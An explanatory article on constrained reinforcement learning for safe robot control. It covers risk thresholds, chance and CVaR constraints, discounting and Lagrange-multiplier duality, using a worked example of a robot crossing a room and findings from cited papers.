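# Constrained reinforcement learning for safe robot control: risk limits, Lagrange multipliers and the evidence for them

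## What does it mean to limit risk while a robot learns?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores well. Roboticists use it to teach machines to walk, grasp and drive without programming each movement by hand. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must score as high as possible while keeping some measure of danger, such as the chance of a collision, below a stated limit. Researchers have proposed other ways to make learning robots safe, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes this one as the prevalent formalism.

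### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a mobile robot has to cross a room to reach its charging dock. Its state at each moment consists of its position, its speed, and what its sensors detect about nearby furniture. The robot chooses an action, such as a speed for each wheel, according to a rule called the policy. In current work the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each available action. After every action the robot receives a reward, a single number computed by a function the designer wrote. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a maze task with a reward of −1 for every step before escape, which encourages the agent to get out quickly. The same reward works for crossing the room. An episode is one crossing, which ends at the dock or in a crash, and the return is the sum of the rewards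 received during it.

Many papers discount the return, multiplying each reward by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. This is mathematically convenient, especially for tasks that never end, but it changes how policies compare. At −1 a step, a ten-step crossing has a return of −10 and a twenty-step crossing has −20. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about −6.5 and −8.8, so the difference shrinks from 10 to about 2.3. The room example uses no discounting.

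Now give the robot two routes. The short one squeezes past a cabinet, and the long one goes round by the open floor.

| Route | Return | Probability of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Short | −10 | 0.10 |
| Long | −20 | 0.01 |

To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that any collision happens on the last step of the route, so a crash ends the episode without changing its return.

### How a policy improves

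A common way to improve a neural-network policy is to follow the policy gradient. The robot runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the training program notes the return of each. It then adjusts the network's weights so that the actions taken in high-return episodes become more probable, relative to the actions taken in low-return ones. In symbols:

∇J_R(π) = E[ R × ∇ log π ]

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected return, or average over many episodes, and R is the return of one episode. The sum of ∇ log π over the steps of that episode is the direction in which to move the weights to make the episode's actions more probable. E is the average over the episodes that the current policy produces.

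OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the company's teaching material on the subject, derives the formula and shows why using it requires no model of the room. The probability of an episode depends on both the policy and the physics of the room, but the physics does not depend on the network's weights, so it drops out of the gradient. The robot still has to drive to learn, and in the plain form of the method, the program learns about cabinets from episodes in which the robot hit one.

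Suppose the policy has a single weight θ and takes the short route with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Then ∇ log π is 1 − p when the robot takes the short route and −p when it takes the long one. When p = 0.5, a short crossing contributes −10 × 0.5 = −5 and a long one contributes −20 × (−0.5) = +10. The average is +2.5, so the program raises θ and the short route becomes more likely. For any p, the average is 10p(1 − p), which is positive whenever the robot still uses both routes. Training therefore keeps raising p until the robot takes the short route nearly every time and crashes in about one crossing out of ten.

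The algorithm correctly found the policy with the highest expected return, but the return did not account for collisions. The example understates the problem by assuming that collisions come on the last step. Without that assumption, a robot that drove into the nearest table leg on its third step would end the episode with a return of −3, better than either route.

A designer can discourage collisions by deducting reward for them, but it is hard to choose the size of the deduction. Sutton and Barto mention negative rewards for a robot that bumps into things, and the can-collecting robot in their example loses three points whenever its battery runs flat and it needs rescue. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated safety tasks, illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough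 relative to the fine, reckless driving is the most profitable policy, and a learner that maximises reward will adopt it. A well-chosen penalty might prevent this, but in constrained reinforcement learning the designer starts by setting a limit on collisions instead.

### A second signal, and a limit on it

The designer states how much risk is acceptable instead of setting a penalty for unsafe behavior. To measure that risk, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward at every step, and the training program keeps the two separate when it evaluates the policy. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the cost can also be continuous, such as a function of the distance to a boundary the robot should not cross.

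Write J_C(π) for the expected total cost of an episode under policy π, computed in just the way that J_R(π) is computed from rewards. The constrained problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the risk threshold. A constrained Markov decision process is a decision problem with states, actions, a reward and one or more costs, each with its own threshold. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The formalism goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book, and papers as recent as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still start from it. A robot can have several costs, such as one for collisions and another for excessive motor torque. The problem has a solution only if a single policy can meet all the thresholds.

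In the room example, the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A collision ends the episode, so there can be at most one, and the expected cost equals the probability of a collision. (Other measures of risk can give different results.) If the limit is 0.05, the short route exceeds it, with a collision probability of 0.10. The long route is well within the limit at 0.01, but it takes ten extra steps on every crossing. The best policy under this limit is less obvious than it appears from the table. The usual tool for finding it is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty on each unit of risk that training adjusts until the limit is met.

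The human designer, not the algorithm, chooses the 0.05. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced the Safety Gym tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately left the threshold out of the software because they regard it as the designer's decision. They argue that a threshold is the right thing to ask a designer for, because safety engineering already works by identifying hazards and keeping systems away from them, whereas nobody can tell from a desired level of safety what penalty would produce it.

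A limit also differs from a preference for safety. With a preference, the designer weighs return against risk, so every reduction in risk has some value, however small the risk already is. With a limit, a policy must stay within the risk threshold, and reducing its risk further has no added value. In the room, policies with collision probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 are therefore equally acceptable, and the one with the higher return is preferred. A policy at 0.06 ranks below both, whatever its return. Ray and colleagues defend limits by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing risk further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer.

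That is plausible for a motor with a rated torque. It is less plausible for collisions with people, where most of us would still prefer one crash in a hundred to four, even if the approved limit were five. The paper's own scoring rule also departs slightly from the principle, because when two agents satisfy the constraint and earn the same return, it favors the one that accumulated less cost during training. Still, once the constraint is met, the formal problem gives no credit for reducing risk further, so an algorithm that solves it well will tend to use up its risk allowance wherever more risk increases return. An operator who sets the limit at 0.05 should expect a result near 0.05, and should choose a lower limit if that is too much risk.

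Ray and colleagues themselves discuss a more basic objection, that constraints may only move the problem of specifying what we want from one function to another. Somebody has to write the cost function, just like the reward, and a mistake in it can produce a robot that stays within its limit but is still unsafe. For example, one of Safety Gym's easier navigation tasks includes a fragile vase, but the cost covers only the marked hazard areas, so a robot that knocks the vase over on every run incurs no cost for doing so.

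They reply that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s still helps. A reward for assembling widgets carries over poorly to another job, while a cost for striking a person is relevant whatever the robot is building. They also note that the techniques for learning a reward function from human judgements would work for a cost function. They offer these gains as conjecture, and the first seems to me only partly right. It holds for harms that look alike from task to task, but the cost function would cover a broken vase only if somebody had thought to include vases.

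### Safe while learning, or safe once finished

The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d applies to a single policy, but a training run produces thousands, each slightly different from the last, and the robot acts on all of them. Deployment-time safety requires only that the finished policy, the one deployed, stay within the limit, while training-time safety requires the robot to stay within it during learning as well.

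Kushwaha and colleagues define the field's goal as safety both during training and in the finished policy. As Ray and colleagues concede, a constrained Markov decision process specifies which policies are acceptable but offers no method for staying among them while exploring. In practice, many algorithms aim at the finished policy. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists several that break their constraints during training but still produce a trained policy that respects them. Wagener, Boots and Cheng still called safety during training an open problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021).

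A finished policy can meet a risk limit that the robot exceeded during training, as some invented figures for the room show. Suppose the robot crashes in 40% of its first 1,000 training episodes and in 4% of the next 9,000. The finished policy meets the limit of 0.05 crashes per episode, but the training run as a whole exceeded it, with 760 crashes in 10,000 episodes, or 0.076 per episode.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting both results. For training they use the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the total number of steps. Multiplying this rate by the average episode length gives the average cost per training episode, which can be compared directly with d. They acknowledge that a very long run can average away a bad beginning. If the robot in the example goes on for 100,000 episodes at the same 4%, its average falls to about 0.044 and the run as a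 whole passes, despite the 400 early crashes. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* proposes counting the violations of each constraint, which avoids this problem but makes runs of different lengths hard to compare. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies report neither measure and score only the final policy's return and cost.

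The gap also appears in experiments. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a method that learns a model of its surroundings and plans cautiously with it. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the method broke the limit in fewer than 2 of its 100 training episodes. The comparison methods, which learned without such a model, broke it far more often, regardless of how safe their final policies were. On a car-racing task that allowed no cost at all, even the cautious method could not avoid violations, because a learner that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings will exceed a limit of zero as soon as it explores.

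Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that punishing early mistakes heavily can make an agent so timid that it never tries the risky regions where the high rewards are. The robot in the room, for example, might bump the cabinet twice and then stay in its starting corner.

Limiting risk during learning matters more on a real robot than in a simulator. In a simulator, the 400 early crashes use some computing time, and an engineer can reasonably care only about the finished policy. On a real factory floor, OpenAI notes, an untrained robot arm may begin by flailing at random, and it could hit a person standing nearby long before training is finished.

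## How is "safe enough" turned into a number?

The 0.05 limit in the room example was on the probability of a collision in one crossing. Geibel (2001) proposed a limit of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, when most work on risk in reinforcement learning dealt with the variance of the return. He defined risk as the probability of entering a fatal state and looked for the best policy whose risk stays below a user-specified threshold.

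Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, developed the idea and illustrated it with a chemical plant. The return is the plant's yield, and some temperatures or pressures may make the plant explode. With a large enough penalty for explosions, the best policy would generally avoid them, but the designer still would not know how likely an explosion was. Geibel and Wysotzki also thought it inappropriate to combine the penalty for an explosion with the yield when human lives are at stake.

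### A failure probability as a sum of costs

In their construction, as in the room example, reaching an error state costs 1 and ends the episode, so the expected total cost equals the probability of failure:

ρ(π) = P(the episode reaches an error state) = E[ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ]

The sum has no discount factor. It has the same form as J_C(π), so a limit on failure probability fits into a constrained Markov decision process.

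Their algorithm estimates the expected return V and the risk ρ for each state and action, then chooses actions that maximise ξV − ρ, where ξ is a weight. Training starts at ξ = 0, where the return has no influence, so the result is roughly the safest policy available. If even that policy exceeds the threshold, the user learns that the limit cannot be met. Otherwise the program raises ξ in small steps, retraining each time, until the risk passes the threshold. Maximising ξV − ρ gives the same policy as maximising V − (1/ξ)ρ, so raising ξ lowers the weight on risk. Geibel and Wysotzki call the method a heuristic, and it considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state.

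They tested it on a simulated feed tank upstream of a distillation column, which separates two substances. Liquid flows into the tank at a random rate, and the controller sets the outflow at each of 16 time steps. The outflow should stay near 0.8 for the column to work well, and the tank level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Leaving that range counts as an error. The table gives the total squared deviation of the outflow from 0.8 (lower is better) for two required probabilities of an error-free episode. The comparison figures come from Li and colleagues, who computed a fixed schedule of outflows analytically in 2002.

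| Controller | 80% required | 90% required |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller that reacts to the tank level did best, but it had information that the fixed schedules lacked. Of the two schedules, the learned one was better at 80% and worse at 90%. The stronger argument for learning is that it needs fewer assumptions. The analytical solution relied on linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki also applied learning to a version with nonlinear dynamics and a two-peaked distribution of concentrations. The lowest risk they reached in that version was 0.062, so a user who wanted 0.05 would have had to relax the limit or give the controller more measurements, which they expected to help.

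The tank also shows why variance is a poor substitute for failure probability. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 has zero deviation in every episode, so its return never varies, however often the tank gets too full or too empty. When Geibel and Wysotzki ran an earlier algorithm that guards against variable returns, it settled on this constant outflow, and changing its caution parameter made no difference.

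### Counting steps and counting episodes

In the tank and in the room, an error ends the episode, but many robots carry on after an unsafe step. Suppose that the crossing takes 100 steps and that the robot counts as unsafe whenever it comes within ten centimetres of the furniture. All other states form the safe set. A designer could then limit any of these quantities:

- **Expected cumulative cost:** the average total cost of an episode, J_C(π). If each unsafe step costs 1, this is the average number of unsafe steps.
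- **Share of unsafe steps:** that average divided by the number of steps, here 100.
- **Whole-episode safety probability:** the probability that the robot stays in the safe set at every step. A limit on it has the form P(safe at all steps) ≥ 1 − δ.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** the average total cost of the worst fraction α of episodes.

Four invented policies show how far these measures can disagree.

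| Policy | Average unsafe steps | Share of steps | Episodes safe throughout | Average unsafe steps in the worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unsafe steps in every episode | 5 | 5% | 0% | 5 |
| One episode in 20 unsafe from start to finish | 5 | 5% | 95% | 100 |
| One episode in 20 with ten unsafe steps | 0.5 | 0.5% | 95% | 10 |
| One episode in 200 with ten unsafe steps | 0.05 | 0.05% | 99.5% | 1 |

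The rule "unsafe in at most 5% of steps" permits the policy in the top row, under which the robot comes too close to the furniture on every crossing. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) consider cumulative limits like this one often unsuitable for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving, where even one collision is unacceptable.

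The top two policies have the same share of unsafe steps, but one scores better on whole-episode safety and the other on CVaR. Which is better depends on the harm that unsafe steps cause. A robot that has five on every crossing is the worst in the table if a single unsafe step can injure somebody, but if unsafe steps only overheat a motor, a hundred in a row may do far more damage than five.

### From a limit on steps to a guarantee about episodes

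A designer who wants 95% of episodes to be safe throughout can still use an ordinary cumulative limit, provided it is tight enough. It is sufficient to keep the expected number of unsafe steps at or below 0.05. The proof uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Let U_t be 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Then:

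P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ P(U₁ = 1) + … + P(U₁₀₀ = 1) = E[U₁ + … + U₁₀₀] ≤ 0.05

The equality holds because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1. At least 95% of episodes therefore contain no unsafe step, whether or not the steps are independent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the same proof and traces it to 2015 work on robots for space exploration. Chen and colleagues write the condition as a limit of δ/(T+1) on the share of unsafe steps, where T+1 is the number of steps. Here, that is 0.05/100, or 0.0005.

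The guarantee is often stricter than the designer wanted, because the sum counts an episode with ten unsafe steps ten times. The exact relation is:

average unsafe steps = P(the episode has any) × average number in the episodes that have some

If a failure lasts ten steps on average, a limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode on average allows only 0.5% of episodes to fail, as the bottom row of the table shows. The designer would have accepted one failed crossing in 20, but the converted limit allows only one in 200. The policy in the third row is exactly as safe as the designer asked, yet it averages ten times as many unsafe steps as the converted limit allows.

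Raising the limit to 0.5 would not reliably fix the problem, because the length of a failure depends on the policy, and training changes the policy. Under a limit of 0.5, the robot could learn to cut through the ten-centimetre zone for a single step on half of its crossings. When the first unsafe step ends the episode, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's tank, a failure always lasts one step, so the two limits coincide.

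Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the return that the stricter form gives up. Let P* be the best expected return among policies that stay safe for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, and let P̂* be the best under the converted cumulative limit. Then:

0 ≤ P* − P̂* ≤ λ* δ T/(T+1)

Here λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the converted problem. It sets the penalty, in units of return, on the share of unsafe steps. With 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.0495 λ*. The penalty is λ* if all 100 steps are unsafe, so each unsafe step adds λ*/100. If each unsafe step adds two units of return to the penalty, then λ* = 200 and the loss is at most 9.9 units.

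The loss cannot be negative, because every policy that meets the converted limit also meets the whole-episode limit. To bound the loss from above, consider that a policy with no unsafe steps in 95% of its episodes has at most 100 in each of the others, so at most 5% of its steps are unsafe overall. Loosening the cumulative limit from 0.05% to 5% therefore admits every policy that the whole-episode limit allows. The gain per unit of loosening is largest at the start, where it equals λ*, so loosening the limit by 0.0495 gains at most 0.0495 λ*, and the loss can be no larger. This argument assumes that the network can represent any policy, and a less flexible network adds an error term.

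The formula doesn't guarantee that the loss vanishes as δ approaches zero, because λ* also depends on δ and may grow as the limit tightens. In Chen and colleagues' first navigation task, the bound shrank as safety increased. It did not clearly shrink in a version with one large obstacle and a cruder form of policy. In both, the whole-episode formulation generally earned more return at a given level of safety.

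The simulated lunar lander results are harder to interpret. The target was for the lander to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the descent in 95% of episodes. Training with a cumulative limit gave 89.0% safe episodes, compared with 93.3% and 95.3% for two versions of whole-episode training. A policy that met the converted limit would have been safe in at least 95% of episodes, so the cumulative training either missed that limit or used a looser one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the formulation.

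Researchers also have practical reasons to keep using cumulative limits. Chen and colleagues suggest that these limits became standard because nobody had an explicit gradient for the whole-episode probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had a usable gradient but found that the whole-episode cost tended to stall learning on a humanoid and a drone, possibly because its signal is so sparse. They trained with a cumulative cost instead.

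### Failures late in an episode

The union-bound proof gives every step the same weight. Many algorithms discount costs as well as rewards, so a late failure counts for less than an early one. Suppose collisions happen only on the last of the crossing's 100 steps, after 99 steps of discounting. With γ = 0.99, a collision has a weight of 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, so a discounted limit of 0.05 permits a collision probability of 0.05/0.37, or about 13.5%. With γ = 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003, and a robot that crashes at the end of every crossing still satisfies the limit.

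Geibel and Wysotzki recognised that discounting underestimates risk, but it also made their algorithm less likely to oscillate between policies. They suggested learning with the discounted risk and checking the undiscounted risk against the threshold. Discounting can also be reasonable when, for example, a task has no fixed end and the designer cares more about near-term dangers.

Mestres and colleagues calculated how much discounting weakens the safety guarantee. They start from the converted limit, which allows δ/(T+1) of cost per step, and discount both the cost and the allowance. The probability of staying safe for the whole episode is then at least 1 − δκ, where κ is the average of γ^(−t) over the steps, counting from t = 0. For δ = 0.05, the guarantee is 95% without discounting, because κ is 1. With 100 steps and γ = 0.99, κ is about 1.71 and the guarantee falls to 91.4%.

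The loss is much greater for long episodes. Mestres and colleagues ran humanoid simulations for ten seconds at 50 decisions per second, or 500 steps. At that length, γ = 0.99 would give κ ≈ 30, so δκ would exceed 1 and the formula would guarantee nothing. Dividing the per-step allowance by κ restores the 95% guarantee but makes the limit even stricter. They discounted anyway because it worked better in practice, and they report that their robots were safer than the guarantees required.

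### Limits on the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk is useful where some failures are much worse than others. Let C be the total cost of an episode and F its distribution function, so that F(x) is the probability that C is at most x. Then:

CVaR_α = E[ C | C ≥ F⁻¹(1 − α) ]

The cut-off F⁻¹(1 − α) is the value at risk, the cost that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest. With 1,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the estimate of conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst 50. If many episodes tie at the cut-off, only enough of them count to make up the 50. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost.

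Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed algorithms for limits on CVaR and for chance constraints on the total cost. Notation varies between papers. For example, *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses α for the confidence level, so 0.95 there corresponds to 0.05 here.

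In the original room example, CVaR adds no information beyond the collision probability, because the cost of an episode is 0 or 1 and CVaR is therefore that probability divided by α, capped at 1. CVaR is useful when the total cost of an episode can range from one unsafe step to hundreds.

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still exceed that limit in most episodes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. An agent can move or stay put at each of two steps, and every move brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on expected cost is 1.95. If the agent moves with probability 0.9 at each step, its expected cost is 1.8, which is within the limit. But it moves twice in 81% of episodes, and each of those episodes has a cost of 2.

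Their algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic, limits CVaR instead. Soft actor-critic is a standard method that reuses past experience and rewards some randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. Yang and colleagues added a critic that predicts both the mean Q and the variance V of the cost still to come. They assume that this cost follows a normal distribution, which gives a simple formula:

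CVaR_α = Q + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α] √V

φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For α = 0.1 the factor in brackets is about 1.75, so the predicted mean plus 1.75 standard deviations has to stay below the limit. As in the usual method, a multiplier rises when the prediction is over the limit and falls when it is under.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The cost limit was 15, and each method had 300 test runs. A version that limited only the average cost had a mean of 14.3, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 141.8. Those runs accounted for nearly all the cost, since a tenth of 141.8 is 14.2. With a CVaR limit at α = 0.1, the worst tenth averaged 14.3 and the overall mean was 1.4, but the average return fell from 0.27 to −0.43.

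The reduction in extreme costs is large, but the tail limit may not explain all of it. At α = 0.9, the algorithm should behave almost like the version that limits the average, but its mean cost was only 4.2 and its return was higher, at 0.56. Each method had three training runs, so chance may have contributed. The normal distribution also fits poorly when costs are close to zero in most runs and very high in a few, although the finished policy kept its measured CVaR within the limit.

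### Limits at every step and in every state

A designer can also limit the cost at each step separately. Wachi and colleagues describe versions that limit the expected cost at every step, and stricter ones that require the cost itself to stay below its threshold at every step with probability 1. The threshold can change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road.

A risk limit applied to each step is much looser than the same limit applied to a whole episode. A robot with an independent 5% chance of being unsafe at each of 100 steps completes the episode safely only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a limit on an episode's total cost into a limit at each step by tracking the unused allowance. If a robot is allowed five unsafe steps and has already used three, two remain. Adding the remaining allowance to the robot's state lets an algorithm for per-step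 limits handle the limit on the total.

Geibel and Wysotzki limited the probability of failure from each state where the robot might start. On a six-by-six grid with a threshold of 0.13, the policy with the highest return exceeded the limit from two of the 25 starting cells. Its average failure probability over all the cells could still have been below the threshold. Their algorithm found a policy that met the limit from all 25.

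A risk limit of zero would have been impossible to meet there. The agent moved in an unintended direction with probability 0.21, so no action taken next to an error state was completely safe. Wachi and colleagues warn that requiring zero risk, where it is possible, usually lowers the return.

### Who chooses the threshold?

All these formulations leave the choice of number to the user. Geibel and Wysotzki describe their threshold as a measure of how risk-averse the agent should be, and for the tank they used probabilities of 80% and 90% from the earlier study. Chen and colleagues set 1 − δ = 0.95 without giving a reason. Yang and colleagues chose 15 without deriving it from an acceptable rate of harm. None of the three groups took its number from a robot safety standard or a risk analysis.

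One way to choose a threshold is to measure how much performance is lost as it rises. In the tank, raising the required probability from 80% to 90% increased the reacting controller's deviation from 0.0076 to 0.0200. An engineer could compute such figures for a range of thresholds and pick one. This is practical, but the limit then depends on how much performance the engineer is willing to give up, the kind of trade-off a fixed limit was supposed to avoid.

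A designer can instead start from the harm that people will tolerate. If the robot makes 200 crossings a day, a collision probability of 0.05 per crossing means about ten collisions a day. One collision a year would require a probability of about 1 in 73,000. The risk allowed by a limit also depends on how the designer defines an episode. If each crossing is split into two episodes and the limit stays at 0.05 for each, the probability of a collision during the crossing can rise to almost 0.10.

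Low thresholds are also hard to check. As a rule of thumb, n episodes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate of 1 in 73,000 would take about 219,000 crossings without a collision. Chen and colleagues tested their navigation and lander policies on 500 and 200 episodes, enough to tell a policy that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 15% of the time. The difficulty of checking lower thresholds may be one reason researchers so often choose ones like 0.05, even though few owners of a real robot would accept ten collisions a day.

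## How does a Lagrange multiplier trade reward against risk?

Once somebody has chosen a limit, such as a collision probability of 0.05 per crossing, the robot still has to find the best policy within it. The plain policy gradient ignores the limit. The method of Lagrange multipliers brings it in as a price:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

L is the Lagrangian, and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. The Lagrangian subtracts λ from a policy's return for each unit of risk above d and adds λ for each unit below it. In the room, one unit of risk means a collision is certain, so λ = 50 subtracts 50 per crash and adds 2.5 per crossing (50 × 0.05). The 2.5 is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. For any fixed λ, an ordinary learning algorithm can therefore maximise the Lagrangian by training on the penalised reward, which is the reward minus λ times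 the cost.

### The price at which the routes tie

With d = 0.05, the short route scores −10 − 0.05λ and the long route scores −20 + 0.04λ.

| λ | Short route | Long route | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| 50 | −12.5 | −18 | −12.5 |
| 100 | −15 | −16 | −15 |
| 111.1 | −15.56 | −15.56 | −15.56 |
| 150 | −17.5 | −14 | −14 |
| 200 | −20 | −12 | −12 |

A policy that sometimes takes one route and sometimes the other scores between the two, so the last column gives the highest score any policy can reach at that value of λ. This highest score, as a function of λ, is the dual function, D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

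No policy that respects the limit can have a return above D(λ), whatever the value of λ. The best policy within the limit has a risk of at most d, so its Lagrangian score is at least as high as its return. D(λ) is the highest score of all policies, so it is also at least as high as that return. Every row of the table therefore gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum, and the lowest value in the last column is the tightest of these bounds.

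That lowest value is easy to find because the dual function is convex, or bowl-shaped. For any one policy, the graph of L against λ is a straight line, and the maximum of straight lines is always convex. This holds however complicated the robot and the room are, so a program that keeps stepping downhill cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest value.

Here the bound is lowest where the two routes tie, at λ* = 10/0.09 ≈ 111.1, and its value there is −15.56. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its risk is 0.10p + 0.01(1 − p), which equals the limit of 0.05 when p = 4/9. Its return is then −10 × 4/9 − 20 × 5/9 = −15.56, which matches the bound. So the best policy under the limit chooses its route at random, taking the short one on average in four of every nine crossings.

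### What the multiplier measures

λ* is the return gained per unit of extra permitted risk. If the designer loosens the limit from 0.05 to 0.06, the robot can take the short route 5/9 of the time, and its return rises by 1.11 to −14.44. This gain is λ* (111.1) times the extra risk (0.01). With a limit above 0.10, the short route is always allowed and λ* is zero. With a limit below 0.01, no policy qualifies, and D(λ) keeps falling as λ rises. A multiplier that keeps climbing can therefore be a sign that the limit is impossible to meet.

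The multiplier, which is the return gained per unit of extra collision probability, is the same for every limit between 0.01 and 0.10 only because the room has two routes. If there were a third route with a return of −14 and a collision probability of 0.04, the multiplier would be 200 for limits between 0.01 and 0.04 and about 67 for limits between 0.04 and 0.10.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this trade-off on eight simulated navigation and running tasks. They trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ, from about 0.1 to 10, and plotted average return against average cost. The slope differed between tasks and along each task's curve. The steeper the curve, the more return the policy loses when the designer tightens the cost limit by a given amount.

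### Why the bound is exact

In the room, the lowest value of the dual function equals the best return under the limit, so the duality gap, which is the difference between them, is zero. We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with risk on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, and drawing a line of slope λ through each point. The height of a policy's line at risk d is J_R + λ(d − J_C), which is L(π, λ). Computing D(λ) therefore means finding the highest line of slope λ that touches the set of achievable points.

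The achievable points in the room form a straight segment from the long route to the short one. At λ*, the line lies along the segment and passes through the best point within the limit. This also works for any convex set, meaning one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

If the robot instead had to take the same route every time, only the two end points would remain. The best policy within the limit would be the long route, with a return of −20. The dual function would not change, so its minimum would still be −15.56 and the gap would be 4.44.

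*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero for a broad class of constrained Markov decision processes, even though return is not a concave function of the policy and non-concave problems often have gaps. The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, which is the discounted share of time that the robot spends in each state taking each action. Return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. The set of possible occupation measures is convex, so for any two policies there is a policy whose return and cost lie halfway between theirs.

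A single policy can reproduce an even mix of the two policies by averaging their action probabilities in each state, with each policy weighted by how often it reaches that state. Suppose the short route requires the robot to turn towards the cabinet and then enter the gap beside it. The first policy always does both. The second never turns towards the cabinet and would drive back if placed at the gap. Because only the first policy reaches the gap, the combined policy always enters the gap once it gets there, so it takes the short route on half of crossings. A plain average would turn towards the cabinet half the time and then enter the gap on only half of those occasions, so it would take the short route on a quarter of crossings.

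The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and the policy must be free to assign any probabilities to the actions in each state. At least one policy must also stay strictly within the limit. This is Slater's condition, which the long route satisfies at 0.01.

Even with these assumptions and a zero gap, the problem is still hard, because evaluating D(λ) at a single value of λ requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem to its global maximum. Paternain and colleagues assume an algorithm that always comes within a fixed distance of that maximum. Under this assumption, they prove how close the dual value gets to the optimum, but this does not guarantee that the policy in use at that moment has the right return or risk.

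They illustrated the theory on a grid where an agent could reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one. The measured gap fell to almost zero when a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy at each λ. It shrank more slowly when a single policy-gradient step replaced that algorithm.

### Where a gap can open

A neural network cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss in the dual value by

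(B₀ + λB) ε/(1 − γ)

where B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost per step, ε is the network's worst error in reproducing a policy's action probabilities, and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. The loss goes to zero with ε, and they conclude that using a good network costs almost nothing. That depends on the constants. With B₀ = B = 1, λ = 111, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 11.2, more than the whole difference in return between the two routes. The true loss may be much smaller, but the theorem does not promise it. In their grid experiment, forcing the policy to treat neighbouring cells alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn the task.

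They also concede that most networks in use don't satisfy the assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A network that outputs a mean heading with some scatter around it cannot easily send the robot left of the cabinet on four crossings and right on five, and a heading between the two might point at the cabinet.

The proof does not carry over to a limit on whole-episode safety. Policies with the same share of unsafe steps can differ in how many episodes they keep safe, so the whole-episode probability is not a weighted sum over the occupation measure. Chen and colleagues show in their Corollary 1 that the gap is at most λ*δT/(T + 1). This is also their bound on the loss from converting to a cumulative limit, and it was 9.9 in the earlier example.

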